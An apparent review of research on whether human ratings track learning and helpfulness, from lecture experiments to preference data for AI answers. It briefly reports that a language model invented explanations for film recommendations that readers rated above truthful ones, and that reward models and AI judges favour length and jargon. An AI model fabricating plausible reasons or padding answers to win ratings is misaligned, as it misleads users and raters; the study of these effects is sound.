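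The Harvard result has limits. The students took the test straight after class, so it does not show how much they remembered a week later. In The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*, Deslauriers said that students who admire a superstar lecturer will not remember the material an hour later, but the experiment did not test that. The students were also new to such intensive group work. In a later course, an instructor spent 20 minutes near the start explaining why active learning can feel unproductive. By the end of the semester, more than 65% of the students said their opinion of its effectiveness had improved.

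Studies of other students have found opposite reactions to active teaching. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* analyses survey data from actual courses, in which 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt that they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in lecture-based classes. But in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024) report a crossover experiment much like Harvard's, in which 146 medical students both learned more and felt they had learned more from the active session. Their scores were 0.27 SD higher, and their feeling of learning was 0.56 SD higher, the same size as the drop in feeling of learning at Harvard.

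The medical students had already worked in teams during their first year, and they discussed each question for only a minute or two before hearing the answer. Either fact could explain why they did not find the active session frustrating. People do not always dislike the explanation that teaches them more, but they are most likely to when it makes them struggle in an unfamiliar way.

### Videos that raise or repeat misconceptions

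Many people believe that a moving object needs a constant force to keep it moving. A physics teacher can state the correct law, or can first bring up the mistaken belief and explain what is wrong with it. Mead (2023) explains in his summary *Saying the wrong thing* that it was not obvious that bringing up the mistake would help, since it could just give students more to think about.

Derek Muller, who later created the YouTube channel Veritasium, tested this with Bewes and other colleagues at the University of Sydney. In a 2008 paper also called *Saying the wrong thing*, they randomly assigned 364 first-year physics students to one of four presentations on Newton's first and second laws. The first was a concise lecture, and the second added interesting extra information to it. The third stated common misconceptions and refuted them. The fourth covered the same material as the third, but as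 a conversation between a tutor and a student who held the misconceptions.

Students learned more from the presentations that included misconceptions. *Raising cognitive load with linear multimedia to promote conceptual change* (Muller, Sharma and Reimann, 2008) reports interviews from related experiments with 272 students, which suggest that hearing the mistaken ideas made students work harder to understand the material. *Helll-ooo! Watching Videos Does Not Necessarily Lead to Learning* (Norris, 2015) describes Muller's conclusion that the clear, concise and easy videos common in science education are not particularly effective. The experiment mainly compared what students learned from the four versions, so it is better evidence about learning than about ratings.

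Kulgemeyer and Wittwer studied the opposite case, in which a video presents a misconception as the truth. They made two videos about force that were similar in length and in how easy they were to follow. One gave the scientific explanation, and the other gave a wrong explanation that fits everyday experience. Each of the 149 participants, physics learners who knew little about the subject, saw one of the videos. The two groups felt they had understood the topic equally well, but the group that saw the wrong explanation came away with more misconceptions and fewer correct ideas.

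A rating of understanding would therefore not have distinguished a correct explanation from a false one. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer also suspect that YouTube viewers might rate misleading videos higher, because a familiar mistake can be more appealing than the truth, but they leave that question to future research. Viewers with more background knowledge might have noticed the errors.

### Course evaluations at universities

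Experiments usually cover one or two lessons, whereas universities collect ratings after a whole course, when students have had weeks to find out how much they understand. In a 2005 survey that Carpenter and colleagues cite, 87% of university administrators said they used these ratings in decisions about matters such as promotion and pay.

Simply comparing ratings with grades is misleading, because students may reward a teacher for marking generously. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying a large course that several instructors teach in parallel, with one common exam. They then check whether students of higher-rated instructors score higher on the exam. Among studies that used independent tests, Carpenter and colleagues list some that found a positive relationship between ratings and scores, some that found none, and one that found a negative relationship.

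Meta-analyses have also disagreed. In 1981, Peter Cohen combined studies of parallel classes and found a correlation of 0.43 between ratings and achievement, which for decades supported the view that students can recognise good teaching. In 2017, Uttl, White and Gonzalez reanalysed this research and concluded that ratings and learning are unrelated. Many of the older studies covered only a few classes, and small studies with large correlations had inflated the average. After correcting for this, they estimated that ratings account for at most 1% of the variation in learning, compared with the about 18% implied by Cohen's correlation.

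Even a common exam at the end of a course measures learning only at that point. The economists Scott Carrell and James West examined what happened afterwards in a 2010 study of more than 10,000 students at the US Air Force Academy. The academy assigns students to professors at random in required courses, gives every class the same exam, and requires students to take more advanced courses in the same subjects. These rules let them compare professors without worrying that the best students had chosen the most popular ones.

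Professors with better ratings tended to have students who did better in the introductory course but worse in the later courses that built on it. One possible explanation is that some professors prepared students narrowly for the exam, while others taught for a deeper understanding that was harder to acquire but helped them in later courses. If so, the students' ratings reflected how well a course was preparing them for its own exam, but not how well it was preparing them for the courses that followed.

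### What ratings measure besides learning

Defenders of student evaluations can reply that they were never meant to measure only learning. Students can judge well whether a lecturer arrives on time, meets their responsibilities or is a supportive mentor. Carpenter and colleagues make this point themselves, and add that an inspiring teacher may lead students to take more courses in a subject or choose it as a career. A test at the end of a lecture would not measure these effects.

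A well-liked lecture could also improve learning indirectly. In *Effects of lecture fluency and instructor experience on students' judgments of learning* (2020), students did not score higher after a fluent lecture, but they reported more interest in the material and more willingness to attend class. In the second online experiment by Witherby and Carpenter, students who heard the fluent version said they would be more likely to watch the lectures if they took the course (an average of 3.25 out of 5, compared with 2.59). Students who keep attending lectures will probably learn more over a semester than those who stop early. However, the students were only reporting what they intended to do, and in the first online experiment the difference was too small to be significant.

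This defence works better for some questions on the form than for others. In the laboratory experiment with an immediate test, students rated the fluent instructor 4.03 out of 5 for organisation and the halting one 3.03, although both gave the same points in the same order with the same slides. The students' opinion of the speaker had affected their ratings of organisation, even though it seems like something they can observe directly. Their ratings of their own motivation were almost identical, at 2.36 and 2.38.

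Carpenter, Witherby and Tauber (2020), in *On Students' (Mis)judgments of Learning and Teaching Effectiveness*, likewise conclude that factors unrelated to teaching can bias evaluations. An evaluation form can still be useful if each question covers something students can observe and the university does not treat the answers as a measure of learning. Thumbs-up clicks and overall preferences for AI answers, however, combine learning, enjoyment and convenience in a single judgment.

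### From students to raters of AI answers

The Harvard experiment is the closest match to the two answers about the medical test. Answer A resembles the lecture because it works through the whole calculation, while Answer B resembles the active class because it asks the reader to find the fraction before showing the solution. The Harvard results suggest that raters would prefer A but learn more from B, although the results from the medical students suggest that some raters might prefer B. Reading an answer is much less demanding than 90 minutes of group work, so the differences in preference and learning could both be smaller.

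In the longer lectures, a fluent voice had fairly little effect on students' predictions of their own test scores but a larger effect on their ratings of the instructor. Picking the better of two AI answers is more like rating an instructor, because raters judge the explanation rather than predict what they will remember.

The length of the material may also matter. In the 22-minute lecture, students had time to notice how hard the subject was, and most said they had relied on that. A rater spends only a few minutes on an AI answer, which is closer to the one-minute video that produced the large illusion. But a written answer has no voice, posture or eye contact, and almost all AI answers are grammatical and confident. Raters rarely see a contrast as large as the one between a polished speaker and a stumbling one, so the lecture results do not show how much smaller differences in style matter.

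AI answers usually differ in substance as well as style, and raters may respond correctly to the differences in substance. Experiments that hold the script constant therefore show that ratings can be wrong, but they do not measure how often preferences for AI answers are mistaken.

The students in the lecture experiments knew they would take a test, and many still misjudged what they had learned. Paid raters often expect no test and have no wish to learn about the subject, so they have even less reason to ask themselves what they would remember. But a detached rater who reads like an editor may check the facts more carefully than a student who is trying to follow the argument.

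Raters also have fewer chances than students to discover their mistakes. A student who feels well informed after a brilliant lecture may learn otherwise from the first exam. Deslauriers and colleagues recommend giving an exam early in the semester for this reason. A rater usually moves on to the next comparison without learning whether the answer they preferred would have helped them on a test.

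## Which features of AI answers raise ratings

Answer A about the medical test is longer than B, has headings and uses more technical terms, so a vote for A doesn't show which of these features the rater liked. Researchers can separate the effects of these features by comparing many rated answers statistically, or by changing one feature and seeing whether the ratings change.

Chen and colleagues statistically analyzed the PRISM data, in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. Beforehand, participants had said how much they cared about various qualities of an answer, which did not include length or formatting. They considered helpfulness and factuality the most important.

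### What people value and what they reward

Chen and colleagues compared each answer only with the answers that other models gave to the same opening message in the same conversation. A generous rater or an easy question raises all the ratings in a conversation, so this comparison removes both influences. In simplified notation, their model of an answer's rating $s$ is

$$s = a + b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2 + \dots + m + p + e$$

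Here $a$ is the general level of ratings in the conversation. Each $x$ is the amount of one feature in the answer, such as its length, and the $b$ in front of it is the number of rating points associated with each unit of that feature. $m$ and $p$ account for which model wrote the answer and where the answer appeared on the screen, and $e$ is the unexplained remainder. If better models write longer answers, leaving out $m$ could make length itself seem to raise ratings.

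The researchers measured twelve features of each text. Seven were rough measures of the qualities in the survey. For "factual and informative", for example, they counted numbers and capitalised words. The other five, including length and formatting, were not in the survey.

The model and the screen position alone explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations. Adding the seven survey measures raised this to 22.6%, while adding the five features that weren't in the survey instead raised it to 23.1%. Those five were thus at least as closely tied to ratings as the measures of people's stated wishes. Adding all twelve raised the figure to only 25.6%, leaving most of the variation unexplained.

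What participants cared about predicted their ratings better when Chen and colleagues measured each quality by other people's impressions instead of by features of the text. They used half of the participants to establish how factual, creative or safe each model's answers seemed, then examined the other half's ratings. People who cared relatively more about factuality, for instance, tended to give higher ratings to models that others had found factual. Across the seven qualities, this effect averaged 0.93 rating points, compared with 0.08 for the text measures, which alone might have suggested that people don't know what they want.

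People reward answers that they perceive as having the qualities they say they value, and those perceptions correlate with visible cues such as length. Participants found longer answers slightly more factual and informative (a standardised association of 0.09), but the count of numbers and capitalised words made almost no difference (0.01). That count includes false figures as well as true ones, so it is a poor test of whether people can recognise facts. Still, a rater who wants information could end up rewarding length.

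### Length

Length had the largest weight of the twelve features. An answer one standard deviation longer received 5.56 more points. Later in the conversations, when participants compared pairs of answers from the same model, greater length was still associated with a rating 1.84 points higher.

The preference for longer answers is probably partly justified. Half of the PRISM answers had 57 words or fewer, and among answers that short, a longer one may well contain something useful that a shorter one leaves out. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that people preferred longer answers only until repetition became a problem. Tastes also differ. In written comments, at least 24% of PRISM participants asked at least once for a longer or more detailed answer, and at least 7% asked for a shorter one. Those who tended to ask for shorter answers gave length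 less weight in their ratings.

Other data show a weaker preference for longer answers, or a preference for shorter ones. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses a dataset in which the chosen answers averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940. Balepur and colleagues found that people preferred shorter plans.

An experiment gives stronger evidence that length itself can sway a rater. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write legal documents at three levels of quality and asked practising attorneys to compare them. The better document was almost always longer, so the researchers asked 12 of the attorneys to repeat 300 comparisons with the lengths reversed. They kept the best document unchanged and had the model write a new, longer version of the weaker one. If the best document had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the new version had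 about 1,300. The attorneys had chosen the best document 70.3% of the time in the original comparisons, but chose it only 43.7% of the time in the repeated ones.

Yang and colleagues estimate how much of the original preference went with length. Suppose that length first helped the best document by $L$ and then hurt it by the same amount, while its other merits were worth $Q$ both times:

$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L \qquad\qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

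Solving these equations gives 13.3 percentage points for $L$ and 7.0 for $Q$. On this assumption, length accounted for about two thirds of the best document's advantage, and the attorneys would have chosen it 57% of the time if both documents had been equally long. The 95% confidence interval for $Q$ is wide, from 0.7 to 13.2 points. The longer versions may also have been better, because a longer legal analysis can cover more useful points.

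In the original comparisons, the attorneys chose the higher-quality document about as often when the two documents were closest in length (64.0%) as when they were furthest apart (65.7%). They may have responded to which document was longer rather than to how much longer it was.

AI systems that judge answers in place of people also tend to favor longer ones. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), the longer of two summaries won about 74% of the comparisons that AI judges decided, although the average difference was only 13 or 14 words. Developers can statistically adjust scores for length, but they risk removing credit that a longer answer deserves.

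### Formatting and overlap with the question

In PRISM, lists and headings were associated with ratings 1.93 points higher, and participants found answers with them slightly more helpful and creative. Headings can help readers find what they need, but the PRISM data do not show whether anyone used the formatted answers more successfully. People sometimes prefer a layout that serves them worse. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which participants preferred two-level menus, even though they worked faster and made fewer errors with a single level.

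Overlap with the question had a larger weight, 3.69 points. Chen and colleagues measured it with a language model that converts texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. Overlap is somewhat informative, since an answer on another subject is useless, but an answer can also score high on it by repeating the question. Once the researchers accounted for the other features, overlap had almost no connection with how helpful participants said their chosen answer was. *Preference learning in shades of gray* likewise reports that similarity alone does little to distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones.

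Readers can notice when an explanation only restates the question. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, asked people to rate explanations of unfamiliar phenomena, such as why some candy gives off light when crushed. Circular explanations, such as "because it is crushed", scored about 2.8 out of 7 for satisfaction, while explanations that described the actual process scored about 4.4.

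### Confident tone

Hosking and colleagues tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They gave several models hidden instructions on writing style, then had them summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. The researchers told crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to check facts with Google or Wikipedia and mark answers that contained factual errors. They also checked a sample themselves. The table shows the percentage of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

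| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowdworkers found too few errors in every style, especially in authoritative answers. They marked the most errors in cautious answers, where the researchers found the fewest. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% amounts to about two answers, and they were not neutral judges of their own hypothesis. But neither problem easily explains the large gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

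Another group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the answers. Their ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed. Better answers may also seem more assertive, which could explain some of the correlation.

Later evidence suggests that caution does not always lower an answer's rating. In PRISM, cautionary phrases had a weight of only 0.05 points, while refusals and disclaimers about being an AI were associated with ratings 2.14 points lower. Perhaps people mind a hedged answer less than no answer. However, Chen and colleagues counted phrases in ordinary answers, while Hosking and colleagues changed the whole tone of the answers.

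People also overlook invented content. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) had a language model explain why a system had recommended a film. Sometimes the model received no information about the viewer's history or the system's reasoning, so it made up a reason. The 216 participants gave one set of these invented explanations the highest average rating, 3.63 out of 5, compared with 3.12 for short explanations based on the system's real reasoning. The recommendations were for other people, so invented preferences were hard to spot.

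Researchers still often rely on such judgments. Elangovan and colleagues sampled 19 papers from leading medical journals and found that 9 used rating scales to assess whether AI answers were correct and complete.

### Technical vocabulary

Jargon can make an explanation both harder to follow and more satisfying. Cruz and Lombrozo studied this in nine experiments with 6,698 people. In the first three, they added jargon to a plain explanation or replaced some of its words with jargon. For example, they added "charged leptons collide" to the explanation of the crushed candy. Some explanations were circular, while others gave part of the mechanism or described every step. The table shows how much jargon changed ratings on a seven-point scale.

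| Explanation | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon as replacement | Ease of understanding, jargon added | Ease of understanding, jargon as replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10 (not significant) | −0.48 |
| Partial | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

Jargon raised satisfaction only when the explanation was circular. In good explanations, it made no difference or lowered satisfaction. Unfamiliar terms are therefore most likely to mislead raters when an answer explains little. Invented words such as "dryholysis" also raised satisfaction, so the effect did not depend on knowing the terms.

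In another experiment, participants thought they could explain a phenomenon better if they had read about it in jargon rather than plain text. But of the 374 participants whose own explanations the researchers analysed, 77.7% left the jargon out. A new group of readers gave these explanations no statistically significant advantage over ones written after reading plain text. The jargon had made the text seem more informative without clearly improving what people could explain. The readers were not experts, though, so their ratings are a weaker measure than a scored test.

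Earlier research suggests that technical language can make people think better or worse of an explanation. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (2015) found that people without advanced training think better of a psychological explanation that mentions the brain, even when the reference is irrelevant. But in an experiment with 650 people, *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues, 2019) found that jargon made information about new technology harder to process and readers more resistant to persuasion. *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* reports that definitions did not remove the difficulty. According to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), reward models favour answers with jargon much more strongly than people do.

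### Ease, expertise and apparent completeness

Elangovan and colleagues warn that people may mistake fluent text for true or useful text, and the research on judgments of learning supports that concern. But processing fluency cannot fully explain ratings. Raters who judged only by fluency would prefer whatever was easiest to read, yet in the study by Hosking and colleagues, perceived complexity had a correlation of 0.53 with overall quality.

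Wardatzky and colleagues found a similar pattern in their film explanations. Ratings rose with the number of words (a rank correlation of 0.458) and fell as the text became easier to read (−0.307) on the Flesch score, which is based on word and sentence length. The study did not separate the effects of length and difficulty, and the explanations based on the system's real reasoning were the shortest and the lowest rated. Readers may have wanted more detail and put up with harder prose to get it.

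Ratings may depend on two impressions. An answer that is easy to read can make readers feel they understand the subject, while length and jargon can make the author seem to know it. Either could raise a rating, so a difficult answer might do well because it looks expert. Answer A could benefit from both, since its headings make it easy to read and its theorem makes it look authoritative.

The jargon experiments support only part of this account. Jargon made people think the source had more expertise, whether the explanation was complete or circular, but it made only the circular explanations more satisfying. If apparent expertise were enough to make an explanation more satisfying, jargon should have had that effect on both kinds.

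The change in satisfaction was more closely related to whether people thought the explanation had gaps. Jargon made circular explanations seem more complete, and this statistically accounted for part of its effect on satisfaction in one experiment and all of it in two others. Cruz and Lombrozo conclude that readers assume the unfamiliar terms supply the missing reason.

Length may also raise ratings by making an answer seem complete. PRISM participants thought longer answers were more informative and covered more viewpoints, which are judgments about the content rather than the author. The attorneys in *JudgmentBench* knew their field and had less need to infer expertise from how a document looked, yet reversing the lengths still changed their choices. But none of these studies varied length alone while asking readers how much the author seemed to know.

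Asking raters separate questions about understanding, expertise and completeness might not isolate each quality, because a rater's general impression of an answer can affect all their ratings of it. Hosking and colleagues showed raters answers that a model had written for a different request. Raters correctly called them irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, even though answering the wrong request does not make a statement false.

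A better test would use versions of the same explanation with easy or difficult sentences, and with or without padding that adds no information. Different groups would judge how well they understood it, how much its author knew, whether anything was missing and how good it was overall. If easy sentences raise ratings by making readers feel they understand, they should raise both that feeling and the overall rating, with or without padding. If padding raises ratings by making the answer seem complete, readers should report fewer gaps in padded versions, even when they don't think the author knows more.

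To test whether jargon raises ratings mainly as a sign of expertise, researchers could tell some readers that a specialist wrote the text. If it does, jargon should add little to those readers' ratings. If jargon works by seeming to fill gaps, it should still raise their ratings of a circular explanation. A later comprehension test would show whether readers learned the most from the versions they rated highest.

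## Whether people choose the answer that helps them more

A rater's preference for length or headings does no harm if longer, tidier answers also help people more. To test this, researchers need to measure both which output people prefer and how well people do with each, using the same AI outputs. Few experiments have measured both. Two of them used pairs of outputs written for the same request, as preference comparisons do. Choosing at random from each pair would pick the more helpful output half the time, so the baseline is 50%.

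### Memory aids for difficult words

Students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam, often learn hundreds of rare words. A keyword mnemonic links a rare word to a simpler one that sounds like it. For example, "benevolent" sounds like "benefit", and a boss who gives employees benefits is kind. *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024) presents SMART, an AI model that writes these mnemonics, and reports a three-month study in which 45 students used them in a flashcard app.

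The app showed a word, and the student typed its definition. After a wrong answer, the student saw one of two memory aids for the word and could rate it from 1 to 5. The card then stayed in the pile, and the app counted how many turns the student needed to get it right. After a correct answer, the student saw both memory aids and chose the one they thought would help them learn better. The study reports 2,684 "preferences", made up of 1,693 choices, 389 ratings and 602 counts of turns.

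For each pair, the researchers worked out which memory aid had more votes, which had the higher average rating, and which one students learned from in fewer turns. They then checked how often these three results agreed, leaving out ties. The intervals in the table are rough estimates based on the number of pairs.

| Verdicts compared | Pairs | Agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices and ratings | 80 | 67.5% | 57–78% |
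| Ratings and learning | 73 | 50.7% | 39–62% |
| Choices and learning | 59 | 40.7% | 28–53% |

Choices and ratings agreed more often than chance would explain, so the students shared some idea of what a good memory aid looks like. But neither matched the learning results more often than a coin flip would. The 40.7% figure is 24 pairs out of 59, and a fair coin would land at least that far from half about one time in five, so it is weak evidence that students preferred the worse memory aid.

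The findings on which memory aid in each pair helped students learn more were also unreliable. Each pair had an average of 3.5 turn counts, or fewer than two students per memory aid. One student who already partly knew the word could reverse a finding, so even an excellent judge would have disagreed with many of them.

The researchers also compared each student's rating of a memory aid with the number of turns that the same student then needed to learn the word. The correlation was −0.06. It would have been strongly negative if students could tell what would help them, because high ratings would go with few turns. This comparison doesn't depend on averages of one or two people, but it mixes easy words with hard ones, and a student may need several turns to learn a hard word even with a good memory aid.

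The study counted learning as getting the definition right within a study session, so the results don't show which memory aids students still remembered a week later. The students who chose between two memory aids had just typed the correct definition, so they no longer needed the help they were judging, much like a paid rater reading an answer to someone else's question.

The ratings reflected a possible harm that the turn counts missed. One memory aid linked "obtuse" to "abuse" in a way that an annotator thought could hurt people who had experienced abuse. It received the lowest possible rating and no votes, but the student who studied with it learned the word in one turn. Partly for this reason, the researchers trained SMART on ratings, votes and turn counts combined.

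### Plans for solving problems

Balepur and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on SMART, collected more data on each pair. They took 150 maths word problems and 150 trivia questions that require several facts, and had AI models write two step-by-step plans for each. The plans told people what to work out without giving the answers. The 126 participants used the plans in an interface called Planorama.

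Most participants first saw both plans for a question and chose the one they expected to help them answer more accurately and quickly, or called it a tie. The interface then gave them one of the two plans at random, regardless of their choice, and revealed it one step at a time. They had three minutes to answer, with a calculator for maths and a Wikipedia search for trivia. The researchers recorded whether the first answer was correct and how long it took. In total, they collected 4,388 attempts, about seven per plan.

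Participants had a reason to solve the problems well, since the 12 best each won $50. They had less reason to choose carefully between plans, because their choice did not affect which one they received.

#### Separating the plan from the person

Nobody can try both plans for a question, because after the first attempt they know the answer. Comparing average success is risky too, since one plan may happen to go to better problem-solvers. Balepur and colleagues dealt with this by using *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of test items at the same time. Here, each item is a question together with one of its plans. In simplified form, the probability of a correct answer is

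$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma(\theta-\beta)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the person's skill, $\beta$ is the difficulty of the item, and $\gamma$ is how sharply success depends on skill. The formula has the same shape as the Bradley–Terry model, with skill and difficulty in place of the scores of two answers.

Suppose that people with a skill of 2 succeed 80% of the time with the first plan, while people with a skill of 0.5 succeed 70% of the time with the second. The first plan has the higher average success rate, but if $\gamma$ is 1, the formula gives it a difficulty of 0.6 and the second a difficulty of −0.35. Someone with a skill of 1 would succeed about 60% of the time with the first plan and 79% with the second, so the second is more helpful.

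The method can estimate a person's skill because it uses all the questions they attempted. A similar equation models the time people took when they answered correctly, so a plan's difficulty reflects both accuracy and speed. Balepur and colleagues call the plan with the lower difficulty more helpful. When they used plain averages instead, they reached the same conclusions about preferences.

#### How often the preferred plan was the better one

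The table shows how often four ways of predicting the more helpful plan were right. A tie counts as half a correct prediction.

| Prediction based on | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| The plan that most participants preferred | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| The plan that GPT-4o judged more helpful to people | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| The plan that a reward model scored higher (six models) | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |
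| The plan that worked better for an AI agent using GPT-4o | 57.3% | 62.7% |

The participants were barely better than guessing at choosing the answer that helped them more. GPT-4o did slightly better, so Balepur and colleagues suggest that a third party who isn't about to do the task may judge with less bias. But the difference is ten maths questions and one trivia question, so it may be chance.

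The reward models predicted which plan people preferred (correctly on 53% to 67% of questions) somewhat better than which plan helped them, as one would expect from their training. They also agreed with one another on 73% to 91% of questions, so a developer who consulted several would mostly get the same prediction from each.

In trivia, the best way to predict which plan would help people more was to have an AI agent follow each plan and see which worked better for it. But the agent's results predicted people's preferences poorly, matching their choice on 49% of questions.

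### How much of the result could be noise

With only 150 questions of each type, the preference figure for each type is uncertain by about eight percentage points in either direction. Across all 300 questions, participants preferred the more helpful plan 53.8% of the time, with a 95% interval of roughly 48% to 59%. They may have been guessing or doing slightly better than chance.

The verdicts on which plan was more helpful also contain errors. Suppose one plan leads to a correct answer 80% of the time and the other 60% of the time, and seven people try each. The better plan will get more correct answers in 71% of such trials, the two will tie in 16%, and the worse plan will get more in 13%. If a coin flip decides the ties, someone who always knew which plan was better would match the verdicts only about 79% of the time.

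A simple formula shows how much this matters. If a preference is right with probability $p$, a verdict is right with probability $q$, and their mistakes are unrelated, the two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement} = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

With $q$ at 0.79, the observed agreement of 52.0% in maths and 55.7% in trivia means the preferences were right about 53% and 60% of the time. If one plan typically succeeds 75% of the time and the other 65%, seven attempts at each identify the better plan only 66% of the time, and the same observed agreement would mean the preferences were right about 56% and 68% of the time. The true success rates are unknown, and the verdicts are also based on solving times, which probably makes them more reliable than this calculation assumes. Still, people may have been noticeably better at judging the trivia plans than the raw figure suggests.

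Another of Balepur and colleagues' tests avoids these verdicts. The interface assigned plans at random, so some people received the plan they had chosen and others the one they had rejected. Accuracy and speed were mostly about the same in both groups. If people knew what suited them personally, they should have done better with their own choice, even if the majority's choice is no guide to what helps on average. This comparison combines many attempts across many plans, so errors about any one plan matter much less.

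However, this comparison is better at ruling out good judgement than slight skill. Suppose one plan in each pair leads to accuracy 20 percentage points higher than the other. If people always choose the better plan, their accuracy will be 20 points higher with the plan they chose than with the one they rejected. If they choose correctly only 60% of the time, the expected gap shrinks to four points, which a study could easily miss.

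People who are only slightly good at choosing the more helpful answer might be good enough for training if they made their mistakes independently. If nine such people are each right 60% of the time, their majority will be right 73% of the time, and larger groups will do better. Planorama collected about ten choices for each plan, yet the majority was right far less than 73% of the time, even after a reasonable allowance for noise. Either individuals had almost no skill, or many of them made the same mistakes.

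### What the participants were responding to

To look for shared mistakes, Balepur and colleagues checked whether five surface features predicted preferences and helpfulness: number of steps, words per step, overlap with the question's wording, variety of vocabulary and a readability score. Together, these features explained 12% of the variation in people's preferences in maths and 14% in trivia, after adjusting for the number of features. They explained none of the variation in helpfulness in maths and 5% in trivia. Noise in the measure of helpfulness would also make helpfulness harder to predict, so the real difference may be smaller.

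The preference for shorter plans was partly right, because shorter plans did help more in trivia. Participants also liked trivia plans that repeated words from the question, and maths plans with less varied wording, perhaps because repetitive steps look well organised. Neither feature was reliably linked to helpfulness.

The researchers also read the plans for all 129 questions on which most people had preferred the less helpful plan. One question was about a basketball player who scores 345 points in 15 games, with 4 free throws and 5 two-point baskets in each game. The task was to find how many three-point baskets she averages per game. The first plan uses totals for all 15 games. It subtracts 60 points for free throws and 150 for two-point baskets, which leaves 135 points, or 45 three-point baskets, an average of 3 per game. The second plan first divides 345 by 15 to get 23 points per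 game, then subtracts 4 points for free throws and 10 for two-point baskets. That leaves 9 points, or 3 three-point baskets.

Most people preferred the first plan, but only 30% of those who used it got the right answer on their first try, while everyone who used the second did. Balepur and colleagues suggest that people chose the first because adding everything up before dividing is familiar advice. The second plan keeps the numbers small, an advantage people are more likely to notice when doing the arithmetic than when reading the plan.

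Some problems would have been almost impossible to foresee. One trivia question asked which country invented the sport played by the Auckland Aces, a New Zealand cricket team. Participants preferred a plan that used a single search, but when one of them tried it, the search tool returned an irrelevant page. The other plan split the task into two searches, and everyone who used it succeeded.

Checking the plans for errors would not have solved the problem either. Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts in which people or the AI agent had used the least helpful plans. Most failures came from mistakes in carrying out a correct step. For example, one plan told people to multiply the price of a bracelet by the number of letters in "Jessica", and one person counted six letters instead of seven.

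### Programmers and the code they accept

Software companies can easily count how often programmers accept an AI's code suggestions, and may treat this as a sign of how useful the suggestions are. Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, tested this assumption with 243 programmers, most of them students. Each worked on short coding tasks for 35 minutes, with help from one of seven AI models or from none. Some models completed code as the programmer typed, and others answered questions in a chat window. Afterwards, the programmers rated the AI's helpfulness from 1 to 10.

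Without AI, programmers averaged 400 seconds per task. The table combines the autocomplete and chat versions of each model, except where it covers only one.

| Model | Change in time per task | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied | Helpfulness rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

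Programmers worked faster with CodeLlama-34b than with the smaller, less capable CodeLlama-7b, but they accepted fewer of the larger model's suggestions and rated it lower. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that the programmers' preferences did not match their performance.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because it depends mainly on one model being out of order. That model's 64-second advantage over no AI could be chance (p = 0.12), and so could the difference between accepting 5% and 9% of suggestions (p = 0.19). The clearest support is that programmers using the chat versions finished tasks about 23% faster with the larger CodeLlama than with the smaller one (95% interval 3% to 39%). But GPT-3.5 had the best figures in every column, so preferences did identify the best of these three models. Each programmer used only one model, so nobody chose between two directly.

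The programmers' comments suggest why they disliked CodeLlama-34b. Among those who used its autocomplete version and suggested improvements, 54% complained that it missed the context of their work, compared with 32% for CodeLlama-7b and 28% for GPT-3.5. CodeLlama-34b's chat replies took about ten seconds, twice as long as the other two models' replies. The delay had no significant effect on how well the programmers performed, though people can reasonably dislike waiting.

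Keeping a suggestion for even a minute was a better sign that it helped than accepting it. Programmers often accept code just to see how it looks, then delete it. Mozannar and colleagues checked whether accepted code was still there 15, 30 and 60 seconds later. Code from CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 was kept more often than code from CodeLlama-7b. This pattern fits the time savings better than the acceptance rates do.

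### Opinions after using a model

More experience does not always make ratings match results more closely. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each use one of six models for three tasks: recreating an image, writing a message to an employer and inventing funny acronyms. On an introductory page, a third of them read which model they actually had, another third read that they had a better one, and the rest read that they had a worse one.

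People who expected a better model started with a higher opinion of it. Using the model narrowed this difference but did not remove it. But the quality of their work depended on the actual model, not the description.

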